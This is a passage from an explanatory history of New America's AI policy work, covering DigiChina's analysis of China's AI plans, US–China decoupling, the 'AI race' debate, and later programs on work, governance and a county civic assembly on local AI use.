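Chinese experts also argued about the state's role. In DigiChina's *Debating China's AI Path* (2019), Mei Nelson reported that the economist Xu Chenggang blamed government control for rewarding researchers by the number of papers they published. Xu wanted industry experts and venture capital to allocate resources. Jordan Schneider reported investors' fears of an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, in DigiChina's *Could an 'AI Winter' Be on the Horizon for China?* (2019). One problem was bad data. At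 a tyre factory in Zhejiang, workers hired to climb dusty piles of tyres and record faults had invented some of the faults.

In DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020), Karman Lucero argued that the Communist Party was demanding new rules for AI while making officials afraid to experiment. At least fifteen agencies had helped to draft the AIDP, and they had a history of fighting one another. Doing nothing could seem safest to an official who was unsure of the correct political line.

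### The forecasts in late 2026

In late 2026 the strongest public AI models were American, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. The AIDP's final deadline was still four years away.

Triolo and Webster's prediction about private companies has held up well. An article on interest.co.nz about China's new five-year plan notes that private firms lead the country's most dynamic sectors, including AI, with limited state involvement. A year earlier, *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from the German research institute MERICS, reported a similar division, with the heaviest state support going to chips and less direct help to AI models and applications. The 2017 plan still had some effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits central and local governments with mobilising ministries and companies in the years that followed. However, Triolo and Webster's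 doubts about language have held up poorly. Chinese models are useful well beyond China, and Perplexity, a non-Chinese company, has offered a less censored version of DeepSeek's model.

Creemers was right that the government wanted AI for many domestic purposes at once. In January 2026 the East Asian Institute's *De «cimientos digitales» a «IA en todas partes»* described AI as a central engine of China's modernisation, with an "AI+" initiative to bring it into every sector. Chinese companies have come close to the leaders in AI even though the government still has many aims for it and no single goal.

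Kania's forecast is harder to judge because she spoke of potential and gave no date for overtaking the United States. China has become a much stronger competitor, as she expected, but it has not taken the lead and still depends partly on foreign technology. On 29 April 2026 Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told a conference that Chinese AI "must take the path of independent innovation" to withstand containment, according to *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) by the consultancy Trivium China. Trivium thought this helped explain why China was not importing Nvidia's H200 chips, although Chinese customers had ordered them. American restrictions gave Beijing a stronger reason to pay for domestic substitutes, much as Laskai and Toner had anticipated.

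Lucero's forecast of paralysis looks too pessimistic. China has not passed a general AI law. Its legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. But regulators have issued detailed rules on data, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. Although these rules also serve political censorship, they arguably meet the AIDP's goal for 2025, which was only to begin establishing laws and norms.

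### Decoupling

Decoupling is the deliberate reduction of technological and economic ties between the United States and China. By 2020 people in Washington were arguing fiercely about whether it was wise. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Luo, Sacks and colleagues, 2020) instead listed what each government had done or proposed in areas such as trade, data, investment, travel and encryption.

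They found that separation was happening piecemeal, often as a side effect of policies with narrower aims. It was also uneven, as American measures tended to name China or its companies, while Chinese ones more often guarded against threats in general, supported domestic industry or retaliated. The United States restricted exports to the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019 and tightened the rules a year later, after which the Chinese government put $2 billion into China's leading chip manufacturer. In 2020 the Trump administration ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business, whereas China had blocked Facebook, YouTube and many other American services for years.

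Luo and colleagues called the combined effect a historic shift. Their map is good evidence of what the two governments intended, but it lists draft laws and unpassed bills alongside rules already in force, and doesn't measure how far trade or research had fallen. The two countries have since separated further in advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a series of American export controls that started in October 2022 and drew in Japan and the Netherlands.

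### Is there an AI race?

In the Stanford interview, Webster objected to the terms "AI arms race" and "decoupling" as caricatures. He accepted that they gave people a framework for debate, but thought they "prejudge the outcomes of a huge number of developments". DigiChina's own map used the word "decoupling", though it broke the process down into individual measures, which is how Webster wanted people to study it.

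Webster developed the argument after attending an AI conference in Shanghai, in a 2025 interview with Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025). He asked what the two countries were competing over. A race implies a single track, but in Shanghai he heard more about manufacturing and power systems than about machines that surpass humans. The usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence can also mean "general-purpose" AI, so a Chinese company that says it is pursuing this may only want a tool with many uses. He also rejected the idea that an AI system is democratic because an American company made it.

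In a related argument in *Foreign Policy*, Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang (2019) agreed that China's strengths in AI should concern Americans, but preferred a mix of competition and cooperation. More recently, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* noted that technology executives have used the idea of a race to oppose safety regulation, and that Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump "America Must Win the AI War".

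An argument can be true even when the people making it have an interest in it. The case for rivalry draws partly on documents that DigiChina translated. The AIDP called for a "first-mover advantage" and included plans to use AI in military command. Triolo and Goodrich found that the office carrying out the plan included three military organisations. Gregory Allen (2019), who spoke to Chinese officials and read their reports, concluded in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* that China's leaders, including Xi Jinping, believed the country should pursue global leadership in AI. In the edition published by CNAS (2019), he found that many of these leaders worried about an arms race, but most saw greater military use as inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively.

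There is also an economic argument, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, made to a Senate committee in July 2025. FDD (2025) pointed out that China had built 5G networks around the world and now held a strong position in the equipment and services that depend on them. It expected the same in AI, because DeepSeek had matched American leaders at a fraction of the price. That overstates China's position in late 2026, when American models were ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* makes a better version of the argument, which does not require China to have the best models. It argues that China became a peer competitor by selling good-enough products very cheaply, and could do so again while Americans watch benchmark scores. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, others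 also depend on China for magnets, batteries and other materials and parts needed for robots and self-driving vehicles.

The countries are therefore competing over military power, markets and control of supplies, which answers much of Webster's question about what is at stake. He accepts the military part, and told Hendrix that both armed forces are preparing to fight each other if necessary. The evidence for rivalry is therefore strong, but a race also needs a point at which the leader gains a decisive and lasting advantage. Writers in Lawfare argue that no such point exists unless the leader attacks a peaceful competitor. People who expect AI to improve suddenly and enormously think there may be one, and that a lead of a few months could then matter a great deal. Webster is agnostic about such a leap, but agrees that any government would want it to happen at home. He doubts that the developers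 would stay in control of the result.

Eric Schmidt, New America's former chairman, told a House committee in April 2025 that every American would soon carry the equivalent of an Einstein on their phone, and asked, "What if that Einstein is a Chinese one?" Webster found the question xenophobic, though he conceded that Chinese censorship of chatbots was a real concern. A few months later Schmidt was in China, reportedly arguing that the United States and China needed to cooperate on AI safety.

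### The move to Stanford

DigiChina left New America in stages. On 6 June 2019 it became a joint project with Stanford's new Program on Geopolitics, Technology and Governance (GTG). Wallace said in the announcement that New America was proud of the project but that "in order to achieve its potential we needed a university partner" (New America, 2019). Webster moved to Stanford that year, and by August 2020 DigiChina described itself as based there, in partnership with New America and Leiden. From March 2021 it published new work only at Stanford. In October 2021 it republished its archive there, and New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021) directed readers to the new site.

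Webster has continued to edit DigiChina and to teach and write about Chinese technology policy at Stanford. He told Hendrix that translation had become less important to the project. DigiChina now publishes occasional longer reports, including a 2024 study of American and Chinese barriers to the movement of data.

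## Arguments about AI under Slaughter, Coral and Butler, 2021 to 2026

New America continued to work on AI after DigiChina moved to Stanford, with several programs covering subjects from the United Nations to county government. The programs' publications and events do not necessarily express the views of Slaughter, Coral or Butler.

### Slaughter on work and care

While she was still chief executive, Slaughter said, "Work is purpose. It's not just for consumption." An essay from Harvard's Ash Center about the After Neoliberalism conference quotes the remark and applies it to AI. It cites the founders of Italy's postwar republic, who disagreed about much else but agreed that work binds citizens into a democracy. AI could test whether work still does so. If Slaughter is right, the essay argues, job losses from AI would cause a crisis of purpose as well as an economic one.

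If work gives people a purpose as well as an income, taxing the profits from automation to pay those who lost their jobs would replace only part of what they had lost. Governments would then have a stronger case for keeping people in work or helping them find something else useful to do. Slaughter's remark does not show which policy she would choose or how many jobs she expects AI to eliminate, and the prediction of a possible crisis comes from the essay rather than from her.

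One objection is that people also find purpose outside paid jobs, such as by bringing up children or looking after elderly parents. Slaughter would probably agree. In "Reimagining care", a column for Social Europe, she objected to treating care as a means to an end and described it as an essential set of relationships. In another column, "Beyond industrial policy", she and Elizabeth Garlow called for a policy framework that recognises the value of human connection. These columns are about care and economic policy in general, but the same reasoning would apply if AI reduced paid employment, and society could then give more support and respect to the care that people already provide. That would not help everyone, since an accountant who loses a job to AI may not want to become a carer, however highly others value the work.

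### Coral and the technology programs

Lilian Coral, the vice president for technology and democracy, oversees OTI and several related programs. In its profile *Lilian Coral*, New America describes technology in these programs as a tool people can use to advance democracy, strengthen human rights and reduce inequality.

Unlike OTI's early leaders, Coral made her career in government and philanthropy. As chief data officer for Eric Garcetti, then mayor of Los Angeles, she ran the city's open data program, which grew to 1,100 public datasets under her management. Garcetti wanted the data to help run the city as well as make it more transparent, so Coral also expanded the use of data science and oversaw the development of more than 15 digital services. She created the GeoHub, which combined geographical information from the city's 41 departments.

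She then joined the Knight Foundation as director of national strategy and technology innovation. She developed its "Smart Cities" strategy, which was meant to put residents at the centre, and managed more than $55 million in funding for over 120 grantees. The grantees worked on access to data and trust in how it is used, urban transport, and technology in public spaces.

Coral's interest in how governments use technology now extends to AI. New America lists *'Fear and Excitement' Are Driving AI Discourse in Government* among the latest items under her name. Her work in Los Angeles is relevant because a city that wants to use AI needs reliable data from many departments and has to decide which of that data it can properly use.

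### International governance and security

In February 2024 New America held a workshop on AI with scholars and researchers, which led to the brief *Power and Governance in the Age of AI*. The brief argued that AI was improving exponentially while policy was not. International organisations, companies and civil society groups were proposing standards and new bodies to govern AI, but most attempts at regulation were in their infancy. The brief also argued that researchers had a critical part to play in helping officials and technologists, who were still struggling to understand how AI might affect society.

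Two years later, Candace Rondeaux still thought the process was at an early stage. In *AI Has a New Global Referee* (2026), an article for *World Politics Review*, she discussed a new United Nations scientific panel on AI and how little progress governments and international organisations had made towards global governance. A scientific panel can help governments agree on the facts about AI, but they may still want different rules because their interests differ.

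New America scheduled a workshop called "What is the Third Path for AI?" for 26 to 29 May 2026, the first in its "Shangri La Series". The event listing does not define "third path" or name the workshop's leaders, but the phrase probably means an alternative to following either the United States or China. Such an alternative would go beyond the choice in *The Digital Deciders* between an open internet and a controlled one.

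Rondeaux is one of the main figures in New America's international work. She was South Asia bureau chief for the *Washington Post* and worked in Afghanistan for the International Crisis Group. Salzburg Global's *Candace Rondeaux* describes her as senior director of Future Frontlines, which uses publicly available information to study threats to security and democracy. She also directs Planetary Politics, an initiative on the problems that digital technology and the move away from fossil fuels create in a world with several competing powers.

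Peter Bergen, the vice president for global studies and fellows, is a journalist and CNN's national security analyst. He also co-directs the Future Security Initiative at Arizona State University, where Rondeaux teaches. Amy J. Nelson, a senior fellow at New America, directs the Future Security Scenarios Lab. She previously worked at the State Department and the Brookings Institution, and published *The Arms Control Paradox* in 2026. An archived list of New America's programs includes Future Security but no separate program on cybersecurity.

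### Local rules for AI

Snohomish County, in Washington State, held a civic assembly on how its local government should use AI, after the radio station KNKX reported that some local governments in the state were already using AI without clear policies. In a civic assembly, randomly chosen residents study a question together and make recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 people met over three weekends and put in more than 1,000 hours in total. They considered bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental effects of data centres and how AI could make county services more efficient. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

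An assembly like this gives residents time to learn about a technical subject, and random selection brings in people who would never attend a council meeting. But forty people cannot represent every view in a large county, and their recommendations matter only if officials act on them. A county can decide which AI systems its own departments use, but it has little control over how companies build them.

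New America's Political Reform program and the group Civic Genius organised an online discussion of the assembly for 2 November 2026, four months after Butler became interim chief executive. Other events that year dealt with education, including one in May on the Trump administration's approach to AI literacy and a discussion that New America's *New Portrait of Computer Science Majors in the Age of AI* (2026) announced for 1 December. New America has scheduled another event, "Who Will Govern AI?", for 11 December.
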